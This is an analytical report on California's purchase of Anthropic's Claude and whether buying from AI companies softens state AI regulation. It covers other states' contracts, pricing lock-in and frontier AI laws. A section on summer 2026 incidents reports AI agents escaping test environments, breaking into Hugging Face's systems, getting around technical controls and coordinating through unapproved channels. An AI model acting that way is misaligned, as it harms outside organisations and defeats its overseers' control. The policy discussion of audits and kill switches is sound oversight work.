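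The clause probably does not cover Anthropic, although the company's case prompted it. Anthropic received its designation 25 days before Newsom signed the order, so the label was no longer new. Piedmont Exedra also described the clause as applying the next time the federal government labels a company. The text does not require the officer to review the earlier designation, but does not prohibit it.

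The clause would have made little difference to the Claude deal. The designation restricted military contractors, so a state department that wanted help drafting letters was free to buy from Anthropic. Guidance from CDT could still reassure a cautious purchasing officer who had seen the designation in the news. It would be more useful if a future administration tried to extend such a ban to states, perhaps by attaching it to federal grants.

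Chris Given, CDT's director, told Politico that the designation "just didn't come up" in the contract negotiations. Both sides must have known about it, because proposals were due on 31 March, almost four weeks after Anthropic received the letter. But they had little reason to discuss it, since it did not restrict state purchases and a judge had blocked it. Given was speaking only about the talks with Anthropic, so the security officer could have reviewed the designation separately.

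### How much power the state has as a buyer

The case for regulating through purchases depends on California's size. The Government Contractor (2026), a legal publication, expected the state's terms to affect companies' AI policies nationwide or even worldwide, much as California's laws do.

Purchasing rules may also survive federal opposition better than statutes. The Trump administration wants Congress to override most state AI laws. According to State of AI, an anonymous website, the White House's March proposal would still let states set rules for the AI they buy and use.

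Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms suggests that California's power as a buyer may be limited. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Anthropic gave it up and then lost other federal customers. A threat from California to stop buying Claude might not persuade the company to change its terms either.

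The Pentagon, though, wanted Anthropic to drop limits that the company thought important, while Newsom wanted companies to explain how they prevent discrimination and unlawful surveillance. Anthropic would probably have been happy to do that, but a condition that a company already meets does not change what the company does. Making vendors liable for false answers or auditing their training data would better test California's power, because either could cost them money or expose their secrets.

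The federal government's experience suggests that California can refuse AI companies' terms, at least for office assistants, though critics of this approach can also argue that too few companies make the most capable models for the state to do so. The Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours, and the State Department quickly replaced the model behind its chatbot. California has alternatives too, including ChatGPT, the models available through its cloud contracts, and Poppy.

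California has more power over each AI company than over the industry. If Anthropic alone rejected a condition, departments could use another product, although switching would become harder as their staff came to rely on Claude. If all the leading companies rejected it, the state would have to drop the condition or do without their models. Few departments would want to do without them, because they have been told to use more AI.

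The March order provides the strongest evidence that the state's own demand for AI weakens its conditions. Newsom set the same deadline for giving employees AI tools and for recommending vendor certifications. Claude became available a month early, while the certifications had still not appeared in public four months after the deadline. The tender had a head start because it began before the order, and writing good standards may take longer. But CDT could have waited four weeks for the recommendations, or made the contract depend on Anthropic meeting them later.

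Adding a certification to the Claude contract now would probably require Anthropic's consent. If CDT kept to the three-year term it planned in the tender, its next natural chance to insist on a certification is in mid-2029. The state could have started with OpenAI, whose agreement came in December, but it had not yet published one.

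## How states come to rely on the AI companies they regulate

Like California, other states buy AI from companies they regulate. At least seven had bought or piloted AI assistants by the time Semafor wrote about the dilemma this creates for state governments. It is harder to show that these states rely on the companies, or that relying on them has softened any law.

### What other states have bought

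Pennsylvania was the first state to sign an agreement with OpenAI. In January 2024 it announced a trial of ChatGPT Enterprise, which eventually covered 175 employees in 14 agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026). In an award entry on the website of NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, the state explained that it contracted quickly by using a temporary purchasing policy for pilots. Participants estimated that they saved an average of 95 minutes a day. By 2026 more than 3,000 employees in 35 agencies were using generative AI, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania. Only 721 had a ChatGPT Enterprise account, and most of the others used tools that cost the state nothing extra.

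Maryland announced its partnership with Anthropic in November 2025. Route Fifty's *Maryland partners with tech companies to build an AI-ready workforce* (2025) reported that the partnership covers the state's benefits programme, its labour and environment departments, and the governor's innovation team. According to The Diamondback (2025), the other partner is Percepta, a smaller AI company, and the Rockefeller Foundation is helping to fund the work. According to Anthropic, Maryland was already a customer, having launched a Claude-based chatbot in June 2025 for more than 600,000 people who receive a summer food benefit, and Dario Amodei met Governor Wes Moore that summer.

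Most Maryland state employees have access to Google's Gemini. MeriTalk reported that almost 43,000 of them can use it and 12,500 do. Agencies that already had Google's office software got Gemini at no additional cost, so a state can acquire an AI supplier without deciding to look for one.

Massachusetts made the largest purchase from OpenAI. Governor Maura Healey announced it on 12 February 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined by video, according to Hoodline's *Healey's ChatGPT Gamble Hands 40,000 State Workers An AI Sidekick* (2026). Government Technology's *Massachusetts Is Deploying an AI Assistant for Its Workforce* reported that employees may choose whether to use the assistant but may not use public chatbots such as Claude or Gemini on state devices. The contract lasts three years and costs about $4.3 million a year, according to CommonWealth Beacon.

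New York's technology office instead built an assistant, AI Pro, on top of Gemini and tested it with more than 1,200 people in eight agencies, StateScoop reported, before Governor Kathy Hochul offered it to the whole workforce. Utah gave Gemini to most of its employees, according to Axios' *How Utah is using AI for government services* (2025). Colorado also chose Gemini. Axios' *Inside Colorado's "bullish with guardrails" AI approach* (2025) reported that the state turned down some other AI companies because their terms might have required it to share personal information.

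| State | Product | Date | Staff with access | Price, where known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | ChatGPT Enterprise | Pilot announced January 2024 | 721 by August 2026 | $25 per user a month | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Utah | Gemini | By October 2025 | Most state employees | – | Axios |
| Colorado | Gemini | Pilot in 2024 | 12–15% of 31,000 using it by November 2025 | – | Axios |
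| Maryland | Claude | November 2025 | Staff of four state bodies | – | Route Fifty |
| Massachusetts | ChatGPT | February 2026 | Nearly 40,000 | About $4.3 million a year | CommonWealth Beacon |
| New York | AI Pro, built on Gemini | April 2026 | More than 100,000 | – | StateScoop |

These figures support Semafor's claim that states are buying more AI. Colorado had 1,700 Gemini licences, according to an award entry published on NASCIO's website in September 2025, and the share that Axios reported two months later implies at least 3,700 users. But access is a poor measure of reliance, since fewer than a third of the people in Maryland who could use Gemini were doing so.

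### The federal one-dollar offers

The federal government briefly got lower prices than any of these states. Anthropic's August 2025 offer cost each agency $1 for up to a year and included free technical help, according to GSA. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* announced the same price for ChatGPT Enterprise, also for a year. At that price, the companies clearly wanted something other than revenue from the first contract.

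Anthropic's offer didn't protect it from President Trump's ban early in 2026. OpenAI's offer led to a paid agreement, effective 1 October 2026, under which agencies pay no licence fee but pay half the normal rate for what they use. GSA called this "the next logical step" now that agencies were using AI in their regular work. An agency whose staff came to use ChatGPT heavily at $1 a year could now face a substantial bill.

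OpenAI offered the same terms to every state and local government, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). California's December agreement with the company matches the main ones. So, at least on price, California seems to have received nothing from OpenAI that other states could not get, which makes it harder to see the discount as a reward for gentle regulation.

### How far AI has entered state government

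Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology, made the broadest comparison of states. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) rated all 50 states and Washington, D.C. on four stages of AI use:

- **Readiness:** whether the state has the leadership, trained staff and technical infrastructure to use AI.
- **Piloting:** whether it runs controlled trials and learns from them.
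- **Implementation:** whether AI is part of everyday operations.
- **Impact:** whether the state measures what AI achieves and acts on the results.

The researchers rated each state as Early, Developing, Established or Advanced for each stage. They relied mostly on public documents, such as executive orders, laws, agency reports and news coverage. They gave states a chance to correct the draft, and an advisory council reviewed the method.

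Twenty-six of the 51 governments were Established or Advanced in readiness, but only 11 reached that level in implementation and seven in impact, and none was Advanced in either of those stages. Nearly every state had tried some form of AI, usually to help employees with research, summaries and paperwork. California was Established in readiness and piloting but only Developing in implementation, behind Maryland, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania.

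The analysis supports a weaker claim than Semafor's. States were using more AI, but in April 2026 few had built it into services that would stop without it. An office that uses ChatGPT to draft emails can go back to writing them itself, but going back would be much harder for an office that has redesigned how it processes benefit claims around a model.

Code for America noted that many pilots begin with access that a vendor provides, and that these partnerships "shape experimentation priorities". A state may test what a company wants to sell before it has worked out which problems most need solving. Code for America did not measure whether states could leave their suppliers.

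The ratings rely on public documents, which favours states that publish a lot. Evidence of results was so scarce that the researchers often rated a state's capacity to measure results instead. In May 2026, a month after publishing the analysis, Code for America partnered with Anthropic on a Claude-based tool for food-benefit caseworkers, according to StateScoop. Nothing suggests that the partnership affected the ratings, which do not compare vendors.

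### Massachusetts and Illinois

Massachusetts is a good test of whether buying from an AI company softens a state's regulation, because its Senate took up a bill that OpenAI, the state's new supplier, disliked. On 24 July 2026, five months after Healey announced the contract, the Senate passed an economic development bill containing rules for frontier AI. Leading developers would need an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). Reviewers would look for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or to cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

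Under the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224*, the reviewers would assess whether a model can automate AI research and whether that makes its risks harder to control. They would also check whether the developer's risk report is complete and rigorous, and whether the developer had good reason to remove material from the public version.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." OpenAI argued that frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks lawmakers fear, and wanted states to copy Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy team, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. Google also opposed the proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts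 AI Safety Bill*, which drew on The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

The Senate approved the rules over the objections of the company that supplies the state's AI assistant. This is the clearest evidence that a supplier can't count on favourable treatment, but it concerns only senators, who do not manage the contract. Healey, whose administration does manage it, left such rules out of her original proposal. Her reasons may have been unrelated to the contract, since she was also trying to attract AI companies and stop start-up founders from leaving.

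The proposal may still fail. The House passed its own version 148 to 2 without any rules for frontier AI, and negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. The bill dies if they don't finish by 5 January 2027, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. If the rules are dropped, it will be hard to tell whether OpenAI's lobbying, Healey's economic plans or a shortage of time was responsible. OpenAI could also change its mind, as Curi noted it had recently done on California's bills.

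Illinois passed the milder version, which applied to developers with revenues above $500 million, according to CNHI. It required them to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a third party checking their compliance once a year. Capitol Wolf reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour, and that OpenAI presented the bill as a step towards a national standard.

Illinois does not seem to have made a statewide AI purchase like those in Massachusetts or New York, and Code for America rated it Early in implementation. Yet Illinois, with its weaker tie to OpenAI as a customer, adopted the law OpenAI prefers, while senators in a state with a large OpenAI contract voted for something stricter. Two states are too few to establish a pattern, but they do not fit the theory that buying from AI companies makes states more lenient toward them.

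Other states don't fit it well either. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier AI laws, and the first two are large buyers of AI. Large states may simply buy more AI and pass more AI laws. Most of these contracts are also less than a year old, and reliance could take longer than that to develop.

### Low prices and lock-in

A supplier that expects customers to stay can afford to charge little at first. OpenAI's *AI Assistant & Implementation Partner Response to questions* (2025), part of its bid for the Massachusetts contract that the Boston radio station WBUR put online, shows how this can work. The monthly price per seat (an account for one user) fell from $13 for 10,000 seats to $7 for 40,000. A year of 30,000 seats would have cost $3.24 million, and a year of 40,000 would have cost $3.36 million. The last 10,000 seats therefore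 added only $120,000 a year, or $1 each per month, which gave a state little reason to leave anyone out.

The bid also included 60 days of unlimited access to advanced features, which OpenAI otherwise meters with credits. OpenAI said this would let the state evaluate the pricing. It would also let employees get used to the features before the state had to ration them.

The standard licence fee for ChatGPT Enterprise is $15 per user per month, so a department with 1,000 users would pay $180,000 a year at full price and $90,000 at half price. If the discount lapsed, its bill would double for the same number of users.

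OpenAI's current offer to governments could produce a steeper rise because it waives the fee and halves the usage charge. If those 1,000 people used $100,000 worth of AI a year at normal rates, their department would pay $50,000 under the offer. If both concessions ended, it would pay $280,000, more than five times as much. The offer runs until 31 December 2028, so agencies know when that could happen.

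The increase matters only if switching suppliers is difficult, and switching has costs that don't appear in the contract. If each of the 1,000 users spent one working day learning a new product, the department would lose about four years of one person's work. It might also have to rebuild templates, custom assistants and connections to its other software. A supplier can raise its price by roughly the cost of switching before a customer would save money by leaving.

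So far, prices have fallen instead. Pennsylvania was paying $25 per user per month in August 2026. A month later, OpenAI said its standard fee was $15 and that it was waiving the fee for governments. Competition between suppliers probably explains much of the drop, and it could continue. But a department that pays by usage can still face a growing bill as its employees use the AI for more tasks.

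### Staff habits and borrowed expertise

Training can tie a state to a product even when the price is fair. In its Massachusetts bid, OpenAI offered to train staff for specific roles, help leaders promote the assistant and build a network of enthusiastic employees inside agencies. This would make the purchase more useful, but it would also teach thousands of people to work in ChatGPT while the state bars them from using the public versions of rival products on state devices.

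North Carolina tried to avoid this problem. Its nine-month trial uses Google's Gemini Enterprise, but NCDIT's *About the AI Enterprise Literacy Program* says the trial teaches skills that employees "can carry into any modern tool or platform". Checking a summary against its source is much the same with any model. Automated workflows are harder to move to another platform because they often depend on features only one company offers.

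Politics can make it even harder for a state to stop using an AI company's products. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she didn't know of any politician who would enjoy announcing that an AI pilot had been a mistake. A governor who has appeared on stage with the company's chief executive risks embarrassment as well as the licence fee.

States also rely on the companies for expertise. Percepta's engineers have worked with Maryland officials since July 2025 on a website for environmental site assessments, according to the Maryland Governor's Office. For its largest deals, OpenAI offered Massachusetts a dedicated expert to serve as an "Executive teammate" and represent the state's interests inside OpenAI. Officials who work with such an adviser for a year may learn a great deal, but most of it would come from someone whose employer wants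 the contract renewed.

This matters for regulation when the same officials advise on AI rules. Code for America found that early advisory groups may lack deep technical knowledge. If the only people who can explain how a model behaves work for its developer, lawmakers will struggle to judge whether a safety rule is practical. Some states seek advice elsewhere. Pennsylvania consults researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pennsylvania. In November 2026, New York announced a state-backed centre at Binghamton University that will test AI systems independently, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026).

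The best example of a government softening towards a company because it needed its product is the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic. After the administration tried to remove Claude from federal agencies, Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities. Agencies began testing it despite the dispute, and by May the White House was moving towards readmitting the company, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The Pentagon remained hostile. The government had easily replaced Claude as an office assistant, but it could not easily get Mythos's abilities elsewhere. California may likewise run a greater risk of dependence in its security work with Anthropic than in using Claude to draft letters.

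### Tax revenue and threats to leave

The money California collects from AI companies and their employees matters far more to the state than any savings on software. The industry lobbyist Adam Kovacevich said in Claims Journal's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats* (2026) that unexpected revenue from Nvidia's rising stock had moved the state's budget outlook from deficit to surplus at one point in 2024. He asked why legislators would harm "the golden goose".

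His group, whose backers include Apple and OpenAI, estimated that the state would lose at least $381 million in revenue under a bill that would have made companies disclose the copyrighted material they used to train generative AI. That figure deserves caution because an industry group has every reason to produce a high estimate. But even a tenth of it would be almost nine times what Massachusetts pays OpenAI in a year, so a legislator worried about the budget would think about taxes long before the price of Claude.

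Wong (2025) reported in *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS* that in 2025, the year before the Claude deal, California's technology companies threatened to leave unless politicians backed down from restrictive AI rules. Activists believed the threat had worked, because some politicians weakened or dropped their proposals. That year, Newsom vetoed a bill restricting companion chatbots for children after the industry fought it, though he said he was concerned that it could keep minors from using AI at all.

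A company that left California would still be subject to some of the state's rules, because it would still want customers there. The threat to leave mainly puts jobs and tax revenue at risk. It is most credible when a company is deciding where to put a new office, since it can expand in another state without moving anyone. Massachusetts is exposed differently, because it wants AI companies that it does not yet have.

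The industry does not always win. Axios described California as "hardly immune to Big Tech influence" but still able to pass technology laws, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had mixed results in promoting bills and ballot measures. Campaign money is another source of influence that does not depend on the state buying anything.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known account of regulatory capture, argues that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Capture can therefore produce strict rules as well as weak ones, because a strict rule can suit a large company if its smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

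In the Massachusetts case, Anthropic's support for frequent reviews could come from concern about safety, from a belief that it would pass them more easily than its competitors, or from both. The Illinois bill gives less reason to suspect an attempt to keep out small companies, because its $500 million threshold exempts them.

Research on military suppliers offers a closer parallel to the effect of buying from a company. In *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* (1999), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Valaria Vendrzyk found that news of a fraud investigation hurt the share prices of the largest Pentagon contractors less than those of smaller ones. Smaller contractors also tended to lose government revenue afterwards, while the largest did not. The largest contractors may have had political influence, or the Pentagon may have been unable to replace them.

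These findings show that a government can struggle to punish a supplier it needs. But the Pentagon was both the victim of the fraud and the customer deciding whether to keep buying, whereas California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, does not run the state's software contracts and would not have to find a replacement for Claude.

### Cars, drugs and software

States have long bought from companies they regulate, and being a customer has not made enforcement impossible. California sets emissions rules for cars and also owns thousands of them. State Medicaid programmes pay for medicines from drug companies that the same states have sued over opioids. In 1998, 20 states joined the federal government's competition lawsuit against Microsoft while their own offices used Windows.

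This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the Claude deal is improper in itself, but it is less reassuring about how well the state will regulate. California's Air Resources Board tests vehicles in its own laboratory, so it doesn't have to rely on manufacturers' own emissions figures. Most states have nothing comparable for AI, so New York's testing centre could matter more than any contract clause. Unlike a car, an AI assistant can also help officials draft regulations, including ones that apply to the company that made it.

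### Safeguards and their limits

Buying from several companies is the simplest protection against lock-in. Maryland has both Claude and Gemini, and California now has Claude and ChatGPT. A department that already uses a second product can credibly threaten to drop the first. Having several suppliers does less to protect regulation, because rival companies often want the same thing. OpenAI and Google both opposed the Massachusetts proposal, so a state that switched from one to the other would still have a supplier lobbying against it.

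A contract can also require the supplier to hand over the state's data in a form that other products can read. The data should include documents, instructions, custom assistants and records of past work. This requirement will not make an automated process run on a competitor's model, or transfer what employees have learned. New York's AI Pro, like California's Poppy, helps more with these problems, because the state owns the interface and can change the model behind it.

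Published contracts would let outsiders see prices, renewal terms and data protections. In Massachusetts, Action Network's *Tell Gov. Healey*, a campaign letter written days after the announcement, complained that the state had not released its contract with OpenAI. *Healey's OpenAI state contract and why it matters to you*, by the critical blogger electerika, added that the state had bought through the reseller Carahsoft's existing contract without an open call for proposals. The state described the process as competitive. Both accounts could be accurate, because a state can compare quotes without inviting proposals from everyone. Publishing the documents would help settle the matter, but even a complete contract would not show whether an official had treated a supplier leniently.

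Keeping purchasing and enforcement in separate offices addresses that risk more directly. California does this by leaving enforcement of SB 53 to its attorney general. The separation is weaker at the governor's level, because the governor oversees the purchasing department and also signs or vetoes bills. It also doesn't reduce the state's reliance on tax revenue, since every office depends on the same budget.

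Conflict-of-interest rules cover individuals. They can stop an official from owning shares in a supplier, accepting its gifts or leaving to work for it immediately after awarding a contract. They matter in AI because companies can pay officials much more than a state can. But an official with no personal stake may still want to keep a useful product, protect the budget or avoid admitting that a popular project has failed.

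## California's laws on AI developers before and after the deal

On the whole, Newsom's decisions on AI developers look stricter after the Claude deal of 29 June 2026 than before it, though few of the later ones bind anyone yet. They should look milder if becoming Anthropic's customer had made him softer on developers. The comparison has to start in 2024, when he rejected a frontier AI bill tougher than any he has signed since.

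### The veto of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs do. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters, write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut a model down completely. According to the digest on LegiPlex, a site that tracks bills, they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026 and give the attorney general the full audit report on request.

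OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. According to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, they called it a threat to innovation and criticised its "technically infeasible requirements". Anthropic gave cautious support after Wiener accepted some of its proposed changes. Safety advocates and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, wanted Newsom to sign it.

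Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected mainly that the bill would apply strict standards to models because of their size, without adequately considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. CalMatters reported that he also argued it would curtail innovation. In his veto message, as quoted by the California State Assembly, he agreed that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable" but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

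The objection about size can't fully explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold. SB 53 requires much less of developers, so the burden on companies probably mattered more to him than how the vetoed bill selected them. The veto gave OpenAI, Google and Meta what they wanted 21 months before the Claude deal. Newsom was still willing to regulate AI in other ways, and KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) counted 18 AI bills that he signed the same autumn.

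### The experts' alternative

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he formed a group of academics to recommend something better. Its co-leads were the computer scientists Jennifer Tour Chayes and Fei-Fei Li and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who then ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The March 2025 draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) proposed that companies disclose risks, that independent third parties evaluate models, and that the state protect whistleblowers. It also recommended that legislators consider a system for reporting harmful models to the government. The final report followed that June.

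The group kept SB 1047's whistleblower protection but did not mention a kill switch, the popular name for the duty to be able to shut a model down. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the group's reasoning. AI companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices. In return, they must disclose their evidence, and the government gets the power to check it. The approach should also give legislators information they can use to write better rules later.

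Some people who worked on this policy have since moved to the companies or agencies it concerns. Cuéllar is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). *Trust but Verify*, a follow-up on how to carry out the policy, notes that one of its writers now works at Cal OES and one of its advisers at OpenAI. None of this shows that anyone shaped advice to please a future employer. Few people understand frontier AI well enough to write rules for it, and companies would be hiring from the same small group even if California had never bought Claude accounts.

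### SB 53

In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener credited the experts' report for the main provisions of his new bill. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

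Any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require it to use them. Developers must report serious incidents to the state. They may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

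SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about 0.005% of Anthropic's annual revenue, based on Fortune's early 2026 estimate. For a first serious violation, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost of training the model. That maximum would have been $10 million for a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, and more for models above it. A company would probably worry more about the publicity from a lawsuit than about SB 53's penalty.

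KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53. Meta called the law a positive step. OpenAI did not endorse it. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it had asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had joined comparable European or federal arrangements. Encode AI, a youth-led group that had campaigned for safety rules, celebrated the signing. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill.

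Safety advocates got a weak law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened it by dropping provisions on safety and liability after the technology industry lobbied them. One version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. In an early analysis, Assembly staff called the bill "narrower" than SB 1047 and "light-touch". In a later one, the California State Assembly called it "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

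Anthropic supported California's main AI safety law nine months before the deal, so the deal can't have created its good relations with Newsom on regulation. Those relations may, however, have made the deal easier to reach.

### The chatbot veto

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which he feared could keep minors from using AI at all. The bill, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or disordered eating, or hold sexual conversations with them. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored the bill, and technology trade groups opposed it.

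Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 243, on the same day. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. The trade groups got most of what they wanted, but the decision gives little evidence about favouritism towards Anthropic, because Anthropic did not let under-18s use Claude and so had much less at stake than OpenAI or Meta.

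Before the purchase, Newsom had twice rejected the stricter approach to a problem and accepted a milder one. In 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Weighs Novel AI Bills vs. Tech Economy* described his choice over that season's AI bills as a dilemma between Silicon Valley's dominance in AI and legislators' attempts to limit the technology's harms.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Within weeks of the Claude deal, several accidents changed the argument about AI safety. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" in August. OpenAI considered it evidence that capable agents could get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions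 that nobody had ordered.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, wrote that agents from Anthropic as well as OpenAI had escaped their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations. In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues agreed with him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed this.

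### The two September laws

On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, his first laws on frontier developers since the deal, and referred to concerns raised by "recent incidents". SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, requires the state to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which would check AI models for safety risks. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, which check the internal controls and systems a company needs to comply with state law.

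The laws' requirements are mostly for auditors, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) called them "new audit requirements". Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* described SB 813's framework as voluntary. A developer that never hires a verification organization would not break the law. SB 1047, by contrast, would have made Anthropic and OpenAI hire auditors from January 2026, months before their agents escaped. Those audits might not have prevented the escapes, since an auditor would mainly have checked whether each company was following its own safety plan and the bill's other rules.

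OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the laws. OpenAI also wanted Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, unsuccessfully opposed both bills because it feared that California would create its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

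Illinois went further in July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill requiring yearly checks, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported. If the companies accepted compulsory checks in Illinois, Newsom had no need to make California's voluntary to please them, so the difference between the states doesn't show that the Claude contract made California more lenient. Legislators had also begun work on SB 813 and AB 1405 in 2025, long before the deal.

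### The order of 18 September

Newsom then issued an executive order giving the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish how organizations can apply for designation under SB 813. The order also gave the agency until 1 December 2027 to set up the auditor register, 13 months before the legal deadline. Both dates fall after Newsom leaves office, so Becerra will decide whether the agency keeps to them.

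The order also gave the agency until 16 November to send him recommendations, developed with outside experts and Cal OES, on whether four changes to state law would be technically feasible and effective:

- requiring large developers to have verification organizations on site in their laboratories, carrying out periodic audits;
- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, reports and risk assessments that developers file;
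- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works;
- widening the definition of the safety incidents that developers must report.

Kuang noted that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the kill switch. That bill also included annual outside audits. But the order commissioned advice on these measures and did not yet require companies to be able to shut a model down, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

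The item on incidents exposed a weakness in SB 53. Under the 2025 law, the loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and so does a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. If an agent broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, that might therefore not count. Newsom asked for a definition that would cover the recent incidents.

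By then, the companies had less reason to resist a kill switch than in 2024. Curi wrote that Newsom's position matched what the frontier developers were "already working toward", and linked to a report that OpenAI was building automated shutdown systems. Safety advocates had wanted a shutdown requirement since SB 1047, so Newsom's order brought him closer to both the advocates and the companies on this point.

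### The recommendations of November

The agency released its report on 18 November. Four experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. They supported far more mandatory regulation than did the group Newsom had convened after the 2024 veto.

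According to the Governor of California, the state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Lost Coast Outpost reported that developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would help officials tell when a cap was needed.

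Under the proposed kill switch, a company would have to show that it can shut down its own model in an emergency. State officials could order a shutdown if the company refused to contain a model that had gone wrong. Such an order would work best on a model running on the developer's own servers and would do little about a stolen or downloaded copy.

The report also deals with who pays the auditors. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The report recommends that the state license verification organizations and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence. It also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, noted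 that the report left the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors.

Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report most incidents, and 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk, about the same as under SB 53's emergency rule. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. The report also proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, a public computing service that SB 53 created for researchers and start-ups.

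The safety advocates quoted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) were delighted. Bullock had expected the section on kill switches to be "kind of silly" but found it useful. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project welcomed the proposals for evaluators inside the companies and minimum safety standards. Newsom's office chose these reactions, so they aren't a fair sample, but some come from specialists in AI law.

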